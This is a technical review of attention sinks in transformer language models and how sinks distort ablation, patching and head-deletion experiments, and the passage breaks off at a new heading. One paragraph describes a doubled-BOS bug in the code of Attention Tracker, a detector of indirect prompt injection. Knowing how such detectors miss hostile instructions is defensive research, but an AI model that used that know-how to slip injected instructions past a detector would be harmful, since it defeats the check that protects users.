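### The first position in a study of factual recall

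Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to find out how models recall facts. Their prompts were incomplete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". For each of two models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), they kept about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly. They blocked attention from the final position to every token of the subject, in all heads, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J. They then moved the window up through the network.

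Blocking the final position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the remaining words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject.

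These prompts have no BOS token, so an ordinary word is at position 0. In "Beats Music is owned by", that word is part of the subject, so blocking attention to the subject also cuts off the sink. Blocking the relation has the same side effect in prompts that start with the relation. Geva and colleagues noticed the problem when they split the data by word order. Blocking the relation did more damage, across more layers, when the relation came first. In individual prompts, they also found that blocking position 0 typically caused a substantial drop whichever token was there.

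They therefore repeated the experiment without ever blocking position 0:

| Blocked tokens | Drop when the block can include position 0 | Drop when position 0 stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | up to 60% | up to 40% |
| Relation, GPT-J, layers 5 to 20 | about 20% | under 5% |

So a third of the largest subject effect depended on the first position, as did at least three quarters of the relation effect in those layers of GPT-J. Geva and colleagues say that their main findings don't change, which is fair for the order of events, because the peaks remain at different depths. But the effect sizes do change. The 20% plateau in GPT-J is a poor measure of how much information about the relation moves in layers 5 to 20, because most of it came from the sink.

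The 40% isn't a perfectly clean number either. When the subject comes first, leaving position 0 open gives the final position access to the first piece of the subject again. This probably matters little for names of several tokens, since the useful information collects at the last one. In GPT-2, the prediction usually survived when the final position could see only the last token of the subject, and typically fell by 50% to 100% when that token was the one blocked. (It is a bit odd that predictions survived the first of these tests, which would often have blocked position 0 too, unless it was left open there. One possible reason is that most of the freed attention went to the last subject token, as in the third row of the worked example, so the heads copied more of the right content.)

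As with patching, adding a BOS token avoids this overlap if the model accepts one. Otherwise it helps to run the knockout on position 0 alone and report the result next to the others.

### Models without a softmax

If renormalization causes much of this damage, a model without normalized attention weights should tolerate the same cut. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues made roughly this comparison in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025). Mamba is a family of language models that carry information forward in a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens. One can still write the computation as a matrix in which each entry gives the influence of one position on another, and they performed their knockouts by setting entries of that matrix to zero.

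The experiment used 672 prompts of the same kind, all of which every model in the main comparison answered correctly, and blocked tokens in windows of nine layers. Blocking the subject in the later-middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer in every model. Blocking the first token clearly hurt GPT-2's performance but had no comparable effect on Mamba-1 or Mamba-2. Nearly all of the five other transformers tested, from the Llama 3 and Mistral families, also showed the first-position effect, most strongly in the final layers.

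Endy and colleagues link the difference to normalization, citing the earlier finding by Gu and colleagues that sinks are more evident with normalized attention. That seems right, but the experiment changes two things at once. Mamba may have no sink, and its knockout is also less disruptive. It has no softmax to redistribute weight, so zeroing one entry leaves the others unchanged, much like zeroing an attention weight after the softmax. One could separate the two explanations by applying that post-softmax edit to GPT-2. If the first-position effect disappeared, redistribution would be responsible.

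*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) compares two one-layer, one-head models that differ only in their attention function, on a task where the head should respond only at a trigger token. The softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first position at every non-trigger position, with negligible variation over 1,000 test examples. The other model used ReLU, which lets all the weights be zero, and reached comparable accuracy with almost no attention on the first position. Blocking BOS in the ReLU model would presumably have no effect. The comparison is strong evidence about where sinks come from in a tiny model, but it doesn't intervene on a trained sink.

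### Changing the value or changing the route

The most direct test keeps the model fixed and edits first the sink's value, then the attention to it. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, ran this test on a single attention head trained on sequences of 32 random vectors. At some positions the head had to leave the residual stream unchanged, and at others it had to cancel the vector there. Token 0 was the same in every sequence and didn't count towards the training loss, so the head could use it as a sink.

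Positions that needed no update put 99.29% of their attention on token 0, compared with 1.22% for positions that needed one. After multiplication by the output matrix, the value vector of token 0, the attention sink, had a length of 0.063, about 1/125 of the 7.872 for ordinary tokens.

| Edit | Task error | Change in output where the head should do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 |
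| Use the sink's value from another sequence | 0.019 | 0 |
| Put an ordinary token's value at the sink | 0.500 | 0.979 |
| Block the sink and renormalize | 0.144 | 0.500 |

Swapping in the first position from another sequence could not have any effect, because token 0 never varies. This is the toy model's equivalent of resampling a shared BOS token. Zeroing the value is more informative, because it shows that the head works without the small value there. But blocking attention to the position raises the error nearly eightfold.

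Inserting an ordinary value does more harm than blocking the sink because it leaves the attention intact, so the head copies one wrong vector at almost full strength. An ordinary value of length 7.872 over 64 coordinates has a typical coordinate of 0.984, and 99.29% of that is 0.977, very close to the measured change of 0.979. When the sink is blocked, the remaining 0.71% of the attention grows 141-fold and the head writes an average of several random vectors, which partly cancel. Averaging about four of them equally would give the measured 0.500.

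This toy model was built to produce a resting head, so it doesn't show how common such heads are. Fesser and colleagues repeated the edits in pretrained vision transformers and found two types of sink. In sinks with very small values, as in the toy model, zeroing or swapping the value had little effect, while inserting an ordinary value or removing the attention had a much larger effect. In sinks with values of normal size, zeroing the value changed the model's output substantially, but a value from another image's sink was a fairly good replacement, so these sinks seem to supply something close to a constant.

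Vision transformers have no causal mask, so any position could collect information from the whole image. In a language model with a causal mask and a fixed BOS token, position 0 can supply only a constant. Zeroing its value vector while keeping the attention weights is a good way to test whether that constant matters.

Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero in two Qwen3 models, after each model had stored its keys and values. They did this either in every head or only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention on average. The scores below are percentages, and the average covers nine benchmarks.

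| Model | Where the value is zeroed | Average | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Nowhere | 70.36 | 75.42 | 74.97 | 87.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | All heads | 64.10 | 50.27 | 61.02 | 87.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | Heads above 75% | 70.38 | 75.46 | 76.32 | 87.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | Nowhere | 66.91 | 79.05 | 78.84 | 82.41 |
| Qwen3-14B | All heads | 65.90 | 74.67 | 75.76 | 81.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | Heads above 75% | 67.09 | 79.05 | 79.78 | 81.80 |

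Fu and colleagues call the loss from zeroing across all heads negligible, and take the results as strong evidence that the first token's value carries nothing useful. The table supports this for the heads above 75%, but not for the rest. Qwen3-8B loses 25 points on MMLU, half its margin over random guessing among four options. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, hardly changes, so the damage depends a lot on the task.

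The heads that give position 0 a moderate share of their attention are apparently the ones that use its value. This fits a result from Ohashi and colleagues, who deleted the sink's contribution in every layer of the base version of the same model and found that perplexity rose by almost half. Qwen models also normally run without a BOS token, so part of what Fu and colleagues deleted may have been the content of a real first token.

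The harm from blocking a sink should also depend on how much attention it had. An image generator provides a contrast. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) blocked the most attended token in each head of Stable Diffusion 3 at each step of generation. On 553 prompts, the images matched their descriptions as well as before, and replacing the value vectors instead led to the same conclusion. However, the images changed about six times as much as when the same number of random tokens was blocked.

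Those sinks are almost never at position 0, and even in the layer with the strongest ones, the top token received only 9.5% of the attention on average. Blocking 9.5% raises the other weights by a tenth, while blocking the 70% in the worked example more than triples them. Wu and Summa contrast their result with language models, where sinks appear necessary, and discuss several architectural reasons for the difference. The size of the redistribution may also explain part of it.

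### Sending a head to the sink on purpose

If a head attends to the first position when it is inactive, one can switch it off by directing its attention there. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this in *How Language Models Process Negation* with a method they call Attention Sink ablation, which lets the current token attend only to itself and the first token. The head can no longer bring in information from other tokens, but its value matrix and the MLPs still process the current token as usual.

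In code, this is an attention knockout of all the other tokens, as Zhou and colleagues point out, but the motivation is different. Geva and colleagues used knockout to remove one source of information, and the state in which it left the head was a side effect. Zhou and colleagues choose the state first, and want it to be one that is normal for the model. In support, they report that the last token of a prompt already gives 63.9% to 79.5% of its attention to the first token and itself combined, measured over all heads and layers in six models of about 7 billion parameters.

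They used the method to study why models complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "frog". They applied the ablation to all heads at the final position, from a chosen layer through the last. Accuracy here means how often the model prefers a correct answer to the answer for the un-negated sentence, so chance accuracy is 50%.

| Model | Attention on first and current token | Normal accuracy | Later attention sent to the sink | Later layers skipped |
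|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 79.5% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 53.6% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 78.0% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 | 70.3% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 68.0% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 59.4% |
| Gemma-2 | 67.9% | 49.7% | 66.1% | 59.7% |
| OLMo-2 | 63.9% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 61.6% |

The last column comes from reading a prediction off an intermediate layer, which amounts to zero-ablating everything above it. Redirecting the heads' attention to the first position works better in all six models, presumably because the later MLPs still improve the prediction. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention in the later layers promotes a shortcut, in which the model names something associated with "amphibian" and ignores the "not".

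The accuracies are for each model's best layer, chosen on the same 648 prompts, which tends to overstate them. The prompts are only 162 questions, each phrased four ways, so chance could add a few points. Chance can't plausibly explain the 17-point gain in Llama-3.1, but it may explain some of the roughly 8-point gain in each Qwen model.

A second version of the experiment ablated a moving window of layers and held the attention patterns in other layers fixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell sharply when the window was around layer 14, rose when it was around layer 17, and changed little when it was much later. So the heads that handle negation come shortly before the ones that interfere with it. Patching from the un-negated prompts also pointed to the middle layers.

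Zhou and colleagues argue that their ablation is easier to interpret than patching. Patching brings in activations from another prompt, so a flipped answer could come from losing the original information or from adding the new information. Sending heads to the sink uses only one prompt, so they argue that a flipped answer must come from the loss. This is a little too strong, because softmax moves all the blocked attention to the two tokens left open, the first and the current one. At the average shares in the table, the weights on these tokens grow by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6. But a head that gave 5% to the first token, 5% to the current token and 90% elsewhere ends up with 50% on each of the two, so it copies ten times as much from the current token as before. The ablation therefore causes the largest distortion in heads that normally attend most to the rest of the prompt. Leaving only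 the first token open could reduce this problem, but it would also remove what the head normally copies from the current token.

The method rests on the premise that the first token is a BOS token "with no meaningful information". That premise contains several claims, and they don't all hold equally well:

- With a fixed BOS token, position 0 has no information about the prompt. This follows from the causal mask and isn't in doubt.
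- Attending to it doesn't deliver the answer. Geva and colleagues have a relevant result from GPT-J. Attention layers extracted the right answer in 76.7% of their examples, and in none when the final position could see only the first one.
- Its value vector does nothing. This is false for Qwen3-8B as a whole, given the 25 points on MMLU, but it is about right for heads that already rest there most of the time.
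- The first token is always BOS. Qwen2.5 has no such token, so the first token was probably the opening word of the sentence, such as "Here", "An", "Something" or "What". None of these says much about amphibians.

The third failure does little harm to the method and may even be an advantage, because a head whose attention is redirected to the sink keeps writing the constant that zero ablation would remove. Redirection is more of a concern for heads that rarely attend to the sink. For these heads, a weight of 50% or 100% on the sink is as unusual as zero ablation, and the value vector $v_0$ may not be small. It would be sensible to check the norm of $v_0$ before treating the ablation of such a head as neutral.

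### Removing heads that attend to the sink

A third option is to delete the whole head. For a head at rest, this should have less effect than cutting its attention to position 0. Suppose the head gives the sink 90% of its attention. Deleting the head removes $0.1\,m$ and a small constant from the residual stream, while blocking the sink adds $0.9\,m$. The same head can therefore look dispensable when it is deleted but disruptive when the sink is blocked.

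The main evidence on deletion comes from the single-head ablations in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. Removing a head that attended strongly to BOS hardly affected MMLU scores. The effects of removing other heads varied more, and scores clearly dropped in a few cases, especially in Gemma-3-4B. That model has only 272 heads, compared with more than 1,000 each in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, so each head probably contributes more to its performance.

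The relationship is clearest in the deeper layers, where removing heads that attend strongly to BOS causes almost no loss of accuracy. In the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B, heads can attend strongly to BOS and still matter. Early heads in the other two models attend to it rather little, yet removing them also has little effect. A high sink score is therefore a decent sign that a deep head can be removed without hurting MMLU accuracy, but it is a poor sign in the early layers.

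Harmless deletions can also add up. The same study removed the highest-scoring heads together, leaving out the first and last layers:

| Model | Heads removed | MMLU | Another measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 74.1% to 71.1% | Perplexity 10.2 to 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 65.3% to 52.4% | Perplexity 7.7 to 20.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 70.1% to 69.0% | GSM8K 86.1% to 31.7% |

In Qwen3-4B, deleting an eighth of the heads barely changes the MMLU score, but the share of mathematics problems the model solves falls from more than half to less than a third. The heads were ranked by their sink scores on MMLU prompts at the first step of the answer, so some may have been inactive only because multiple-choice questions didn't require them. Others may have supplied constants that mattered only in combination. Measuring sink scores again on the mathematics problems and replacing each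 deleted head with its mean output would help distinguish these explanations.

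## Sinks at other tokens, and sinks built into the model

Leaving position 0 out of every ablation protects the sink only if the sink is at position 0. LLaMA2-7B usually has a second sink at the first full stop, and some Qwen models develop new ones halfway through the network. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, every attention head has a learned number that works much like a sink but doesn't occupy any position.

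### The BOS token or the position

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trained language models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens each, varying how they packed documents into training sequences. They ran each model on 100 validation texts, with and without a marker token at the start. The third column below gives the percentage of heads that put, on average, at least 30% of their attention on position 0.

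| Training sequences | Input at test time | Heads with a sink at position 0 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any token at position 0 | Marker and text | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| Any token at position 0 | Text only | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| BOS always at position 0 | BOS and text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| BOS always at position 0 | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| BOS before each document, no attention across documents | BOS and text | 83.33% | 2.67 |
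| BOS before each document, no attention across documents | Text only | 50.24% | 2.68 |

With BOS in place, all three models predict text about equally well. The model that always had BOS at position 0 has the most sinks, and removing BOS raises its perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. Removing it barely raises the perplexity of the other two models.

Without BOS, Llama models lose their sink at position 0 only in the first two layers, and they behave more like those other two. Peng and colleagues found that removing BOS raises the loss of Llama-3.1-8B only from 2.66 to 2.79. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the sink at position 0 nearly vanishes without BOS, the loss falls slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39.

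Peng and colleagues attribute the difference between Llama and Mistral to Mistral's sliding window, but that can't be the whole explanation. In Barbero and colleagues' second model, every token could attend to position 0 throughout training, and the model still learned to rely on BOS alone. The difference probably depends on whether an ordinary token ever appears at position 0 during training. Meta trained Llama 3 without attention across documents, as in the third model, and if some of its training sequences began in the middle of a document, the results are consistent with this explanation. But Peng and colleagues say that Llama sequences always begin with BOS, so this is a guess. Llama's much greater size and longer training could also be responsible.

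Mistral does surprisingly well without its sink, given that the small model with the fixed BOS collapses. This may be because its heads attend instead to punctuation and a few short words, where Mistral-7B also has massive activations. A measure that counts only attention to position 0 would miss this.

In another training experiment, *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) tested whether the sink forms at a particular token or at the first position. It inserted a fixed mask token at a chosen position in every training sequence. When the mask token was more than about 16 positions from the start, the first token became the sink again. This makes sense if a sink has to be available to nearly every query, because the 16 tokens before position 16 can't attend to a token there.

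For patching, the safest choice is to start prompts the way the model's training data did, because a missing BOS can change the results even at other positions. Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B (replacing "greatest" with "best", for example) and measured how much the change spread to other tokens' vectors. It spread much more when BOS was missing. Patching an ordinary word is the same kind of change, so it may seem to matter more without the model's usual sink.

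### Full stops, short words and middle layers

Sun and colleagues (2024) sorted models by which tokens have massive activations:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token, and the first full stop or line break | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| First token, punctuation and some words with little meaning | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

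In Mixtral, the sink words include "and" and "of", mostly near the beginning of a long input. A fixed list of words wouldn't be enough to find these sinks. In LLaMA2-70B, for example, the token "2" has massive activations only in certain contexts, such as dates. Sun and colleagues suggest that models use such tokens because overwriting them loses little of the text's meaning.

All of these sinks form early and last through most of the network. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* describes secondary sinks, which appear only in the middle layers. The study fed long solutions to competition mathematics problems into 11 families of models. In DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model built on Qwen, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one solution looked ordinary up to layer 22. Their vectors then became far longer and turned towards the BOS vector, and heads began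 to attend to these tokens.

Secondary sinks last 2 to 22 layers and receive less attention than BOS does. They appear when attention to BOS is weakest, so they may be compensating for it. In Qwen3-14B, they are mostly line breaks, spaces and digits. They occur in most of the larger Qwen models but not in Llama 3.1 or CodeLlama. Across 30 solutions, the study detected an average of 4 or 5 secondary sinks per solution in Qwen3-8B, about 255 in Qwen3-14B and over 1,100 in Qwen3-32B.

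The MLP in layer 22 creates DeepSeek-14B's secondary sinks, but earlier layers determine which tokens become sinks. When the study took a token that would become a sink and replaced its activations in an earlier layer with an average over ordinary tokens, the sink often failed to form. This replacement is a mean ablation with a pooled mean. A researcher who ablates a line break at layer 15 could therefore remove a sink at layer 22, and the resulting damage would have little to do with what the line break contributed at layer 15.

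### What a later sink can carry

The proof that activations at position 0 are the same on every prompt requires that no tokens come before it. At a later position $k$, a head's output is $\sum_{j \le k} A_{kj} v_j$, which mixes in the values of earlier tokens. A sink at position $k$ can therefore carry information about the text before it, and resample ablation there usually has some effect.

A sink that can carry information may still carry little. In LLaMA2-7B, what heads copy from the two sinks barely changes across prompts, although nothing guarantees this for the full stop.

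Even a constant sink can convey information through its position, because only later tokens can attend to it. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, call this "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of the tokens after it, and each receives the same vector from it as a tag. Later layers then use the tag to identify which tokens belong together.

They prove that a small model with two attention layers can solve a task this way. The input is a list of numbers with a separator somewhere in it, and the model has to average the numbers after the separator. The vector for each number $x$ is $(x, -1)$, and the vector for the separator is $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is very large.

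1. In the first layer, attention scores are dot products of these vectors. A number gives the separator a score of $s$, but gives another number $x'$ a score of only $xx' + 1$. Numbers after the separator therefore send it nearly all their attention.
2. The value copied from the separator adds about $s$ to the second coordinate of those numbers. Numbers before the separator can't attend to it, so they don't get this tag.
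3. In the second layer, the last token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens with a large second coordinate and reads their first coordinates. This gives the average.

The separator has the same embedding in every list, so patching in its embedding from another list with the separator in the same place would have no effect. But moving the separator changes the answer. A zero effect from patching a later sink is therefore weak evidence that the sink does nothing.

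The evidence from real models is suggestive but not conclusive. Zhang, Khan and Papyan found two sinks on the same prompt in one layer 3 head of Phi-3 Medium. The head's outputs fell into two groups, depending on which sink a token attended to, and similar groups were still visible in the residual stream at layer 17. However, this doesn't show that later layers use the grouping.

They also removed half of the model's weights with three different pruning methods. The advantage of the method that best preserved the sinks grew on MMLU as they added worked examples to the prompt. This would be expected if tags help keep the examples apart, but pruning changes much more than the sinks. A cleaner test would swap the value vectors of the two sinks and check whether later layers then confuse the two groups.

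A sink can't do much tagging if its value vector is tiny. Fesser and colleagues derive a useful bound for this. Suppose a head gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, its output has a length of at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$. Then the sink's value vector satisfies

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

A head can't use a sink to avoid writing to the residual stream if the sink's value vector has an ordinary length, because the head would copy that vector into the stream. In the vision transformer DINOv2-G, the sinks that heads used for this purpose had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens. Sinks with longer value vectors need the same caution as any other token that might carry information.

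### Three ways to lose track of the sink

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found a doubled BOS token in the published code of Attention Tracker, which detects malicious instructions hidden in a model's input by measuring how much attention the model gives to the user's own instruction. The code built the prompt from a chat template that, for most models, already included BOS, and the tokenizer then added another by default. The extra token shifted every later token by one position, so the code measured attention to the wrong tokens. Kawasaki and Lee fixed this by passing `add_special_tokens=False` to the tokenizer.

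Doubling BOS by mistake is easy to miss because it barely affects the model's predictions. Peng and colleagues found that it raises the loss from 2.66 to 2.68 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3.22 to 3.27 in Llama-3.2-1B. Its effect on an ablation can be much larger. Llama adds no position vector, so the two BOS tokens start with the same vector. The second attends only to itself and the first, and their values are identical, so it gets the same attention output as the first. The two positions therefore stay identical at every layer, and the model has two equally good sinks.

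Ablating position 0 then leaves a perfect spare at position 1. Suppose each sink has a score of 5 and twenty other tokens have scores of 0. The others receive 6% of the attention, or 12% if we block position 0. With only one BOS, blocking it would leave them with 100%. An experiment with a doubled BOS could thus make the sink look almost irrelevant. (GPT-2 does add position vectors, and its sink depends on the one for position 0, so the second copy there is probably an ordinary token.)

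If the software left-pads a shorter prompt with three tokens, the prompt's BOS moves to column 3. The attention mask normally hides the padding, so BOS still attends only to itself and remains the sink. But ablating column 0 now edits a padding token that no real token can attend to, so the effect is exactly zero, even for zero ablation.

If the mask is missing, the first padding token takes position 0 and may become the sink. For GPT-2, the software must also start counting positions at the first real token. Otherwise BOS gets the vector for position 3, and no visible token gets the vector that GPT-2's sink depends on.

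Having full stops at different positions in the two prompts is a problem for models like LLaMA2-7B, even when both prompts begin with the same token. For example, if every word is one token, the clean prompt "Tom left. Later Anna called" and the corrupted prompt "Tom left early. Anna called" both have seven tokens including BOS, but the full stop is at position 3 in the clean prompt and position 4 in the corrupted one.

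Now patch a middle layer of the clean run with activations from the corrupted run. At position 3, the patch replaces a sink with the word "early", so BOS is the only sink left. At position 4, it replaces "Later" with a sink, so the model has three. With the same scores as before, and 20 ordinary tokens next to the two original sinks:

| Patch into the clean run | Sinks | Attention on all other tokens |
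|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6.3% |
| Position 3 | 1 | 12.4% |
| Position 4 | 3 | 4.1% |

Heads that normally attend mostly to the sinks would write about twice as much after the first patch and a third less after the second. Both positions could look important in a heatmap, regardless of what "early" and "Later" mean. An abbreviation such as "Mr." in only one of the prompts could cause the same problem, since its full stop may become the first in that prompt. The simplest remedy is to choose pairs with the same punctuation in the same places.

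### Finding the sinks before an ablation

One can catch all of these faults by checking both prompts for sinks before editing anything. This takes one ordinary run of each prompt.

1. Print the tokens with their positions, and check for a missing or doubled BOS and for padding.
2. At every layer, compute the length of the residual stream vector at each position and divide it by the median length at that layer. Mark positions with a ratio above about 10. The study of secondary sinks found that sink vectors were consistently at least that much longer than average.
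3. For every head, compute how much attention each position receives from later positions, and mark those above about 30%.
4. Compare the marked positions in the two prompts. If they differ, change the prompts or leave those positions out of the patch.

For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the attention that position $k$ receives in the third step is

$$r_k = \frac{1}{T - 1 - k} \sum_{i > k} A_{ik}$$

The denominator is important for later sinks. The score that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use for BOS divides the total by $T$, which works well for position 0. But suppose the token at position 15 of a 20-token prompt receives 60% of the attention from itself and from each of the four tokens after it. Dividing by 20 gives a score of 0.15, below their threshold of 0.3. Dividing by the five queries that can attend to it gives 0.6. (The study of secondary sinks makes this correction. The formula above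 also leaves out a token's attention to itself.)

Short prompts also need a higher baseline for attention on position 0 than the even split of $1/T$ used in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). On a 15-token prompt, $1/T$ is about 7%. But early queries have fewer positions to attend to, so $r_0$ would be about 17% if every query spread its attention evenly. A head that gives position 0 a fifth of its attention on such a prompt may not have a sink there.

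The two measures can disagree, so both are worth using. A position with an ordinary vector that receives a lot of attention may be a sink in a model without massive activations, or it may hold a word that many heads need, such as the name in the answer. Putting a different word there should help distinguish the two, since a sink attracts attention whatever its content. A position with a long vector that receives little attention may be a sink that has only just formed, in which case attention to it should rise in the next layer.

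The study of secondary sinks also uses a quicker test, which marks a position as a sink if its vector has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector at position 0. This works only if position 0 is itself a sink, so it would be unreliable for Mistral without BOS. Barbero and colleagues saw essentially no sinks in small models trained on sequences of 128 tokens.

### Sinks stored in the weights

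Some models have parameters that act as a sink. Ablating position 0 in these models leaves at least part of the mechanism in place.

**Key and value biases.** Sun and colleagues gave every head in a GPT-2 model an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$, which belong to no token. Every query can attend to them. With $s'_i = q_i \cdot k' / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the head's output is

$$\frac{e^{s'_i}\, v' + \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{e^{s'_i} + \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

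The model performed as well as a standard GPT-2 but had no massive activations. A third version with an added sink token did have them, so a dedicated token doesn't prevent them the way dedicated parameters do. Sun and colleagues tested this only in a small model.

**Learned sink scores.** In the 2025 model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI describes a learned bias in the denominator of each head's softmax, which allows a head to attend to no tokens at all. This is a single number $b$ for each head:

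$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

There is no value vector for $b$. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the sink's share of the attention before multiplying by the values and doesn't rescale the rest. If $b = 5$ and twenty tokens each have a score of 0, the tokens together get 12% of the attention and the model discards the other 88%.

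*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as ordinary attention multiplied by a gate. Write $Z_i$ for the usual denominator, $\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}$. Then

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_i} \cdot \frac{Z_i}{Z_i + e^b} = A_{ij}\, \sigma(\log Z_i - b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The gate opens when the tokens' scores are high compared with $b$, and it never changes the proportions between tokens.

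As a side effect, adding the same constant to every token's score now changes the attention weights. In an ordinary softmax, the constant cancels. Here, lowering all twenty scores from 0 to −1 reduces the tokens' total share from 12% to 5%, unless $b$ drops by the same amount.

Position 0 may not be an ordinary token in gpt-oss. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues hypothesize that these models still rely on massive activations at BOS, because the learned score has no value vector and so can't supply a constant. Half of the layers use a sliding window of 128 tokens, so later tokens in a long prompt can't attend to position 0 in those layers.

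**Gated attention.** In this design, the model computes a gate from the vector at the current position and multiplies the head's output by it, for example

$$\sigma(W_g x_i) \odot \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

where $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A head can switch itself off by closing the gate, wherever its attention goes. But this doesn't necessarily get rid of sinks. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with gates, sinks with tiny value vectors fell from 0.25 per image to none. Sinks that wrote a shared vector to many positions rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. In that model, the sinks that remain are the ones that contribute something, which makes it riskier to ablate them.

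Another researcher trained a GPT-2 model in which a separate learned vector for each layer replaces the residual stream at the BOS position after the MLP. No coordinate there exceeded about 3 in magnitude, compared with 3,000 in the original GPT-2, but heads still gave BOS substantial attention. The standard models trained for comparison became unstable after about 8 billion tokens for unknown reasons, so it isn't clear whether the change improved training.

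An ordinary ablation of this model would give misleading results. At the end of each layer, the learned vector overwrites whatever the heads and MLP wrote at the BOS position, so zeroing those outputs has no effect. Zeroing the whole residual stream there between two layers affects the heads in the next layer, but then the next learned vector restores the sink.

The other designs cause a similar problem. Researchers usually ablate nodes, meaning the outputs of heads and MLPs at particular positions. $k'$, $v'$ and $b$ aren't outputs at any position, so ablating every position's keys and values would leave all three in place. Resampling doesn't change them either, because they are the same in every run. Zeroing a head's whole output removes the contribution of $v'$ to that head, but it also removes everything else the head writes.

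To test these parameters, one has to edit them directly:

| Design | What does the sink's work | Edit that switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| Key and value biases | $k'$ and $v'$ in each head | Set the score $s'_i$ to minus infinity |
| Learned sink score | $b$ in each head | Set $b$ to minus infinity |
| Gated attention | A gate at each position | Fix the gate at 1 |
| A vector for each layer | The learned vector at BOS | Replace it with an ordinary token's vector |

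Setting $b$ to minus infinity corresponds to blocking attention to a sink token. In the twenty-token example, this would make the head's output about eight times as large. With key and value biases, setting only $v'$ to zero removes the constant without changing the attention weights, so a researcher can measure the two effects separately.

Zero ablation of a head is easier to justify in models with gates or learned sink scores. An inactive head in these models can output almost exactly zero, so zero is close to an output that the head produces normally.

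## How published circuit studies handle the first position

The studies and tools discussed here mostly leave the sink at position 0 working, although researchers rarely report this. One group reports that it always ablates BOS, but this almost certainly changes nothing. Others never mention the position, because a software default or their choice of prompts already determines what happens there. To find out what happened to the sink, readers have to work out what replaced the activations at position 0 and whether the replacement differed from the original.

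### Putting BOS before every prompt

Adding a BOS token to every prompt replaces no activations. It only moves the text one position to the right, away from the sink.

TransformerLens prepends a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token to the input by default, according to *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a listing of the library's source code. The user's code can explicitly include or omit the token. If it does neither, the library follows a setting in the model's configuration, which is on unless the user turns it off.

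Some tokenizers add BOS automatically, so the library adds or removes a token as needed, which should prevent most doubled BOS tokens. However, the setting applies only to text. If a researcher passes in token IDs, the library uses exactly those tokens, whether or not they include BOS.

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* looks for the circuit that completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. A comment there notes, from experience, that BOS often makes GPT-2's behaviour "more stable". The Claire and Mary example in the library's main notebook also suggests this, but it is only one sentence. The need for BOS is clearer for the small models that the library's author trained for interpretability research, always with BOS. TransformerLens warns that they will likely break without it.

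The demo puts BOS before both the clean and the corrupted prompts, then patches every position, including position 0. It uses four pairs of 15-token prompts, and the prompts in each pair share their first ten tokens. The demo patches the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs separately at each of 12 layers and 15 positions, which makes 540 runs. In the 360 runs that patch the first ten positions, including position 0, the patch replaces an activation with an identical one.

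### Ablating a BOS token that both prompts share

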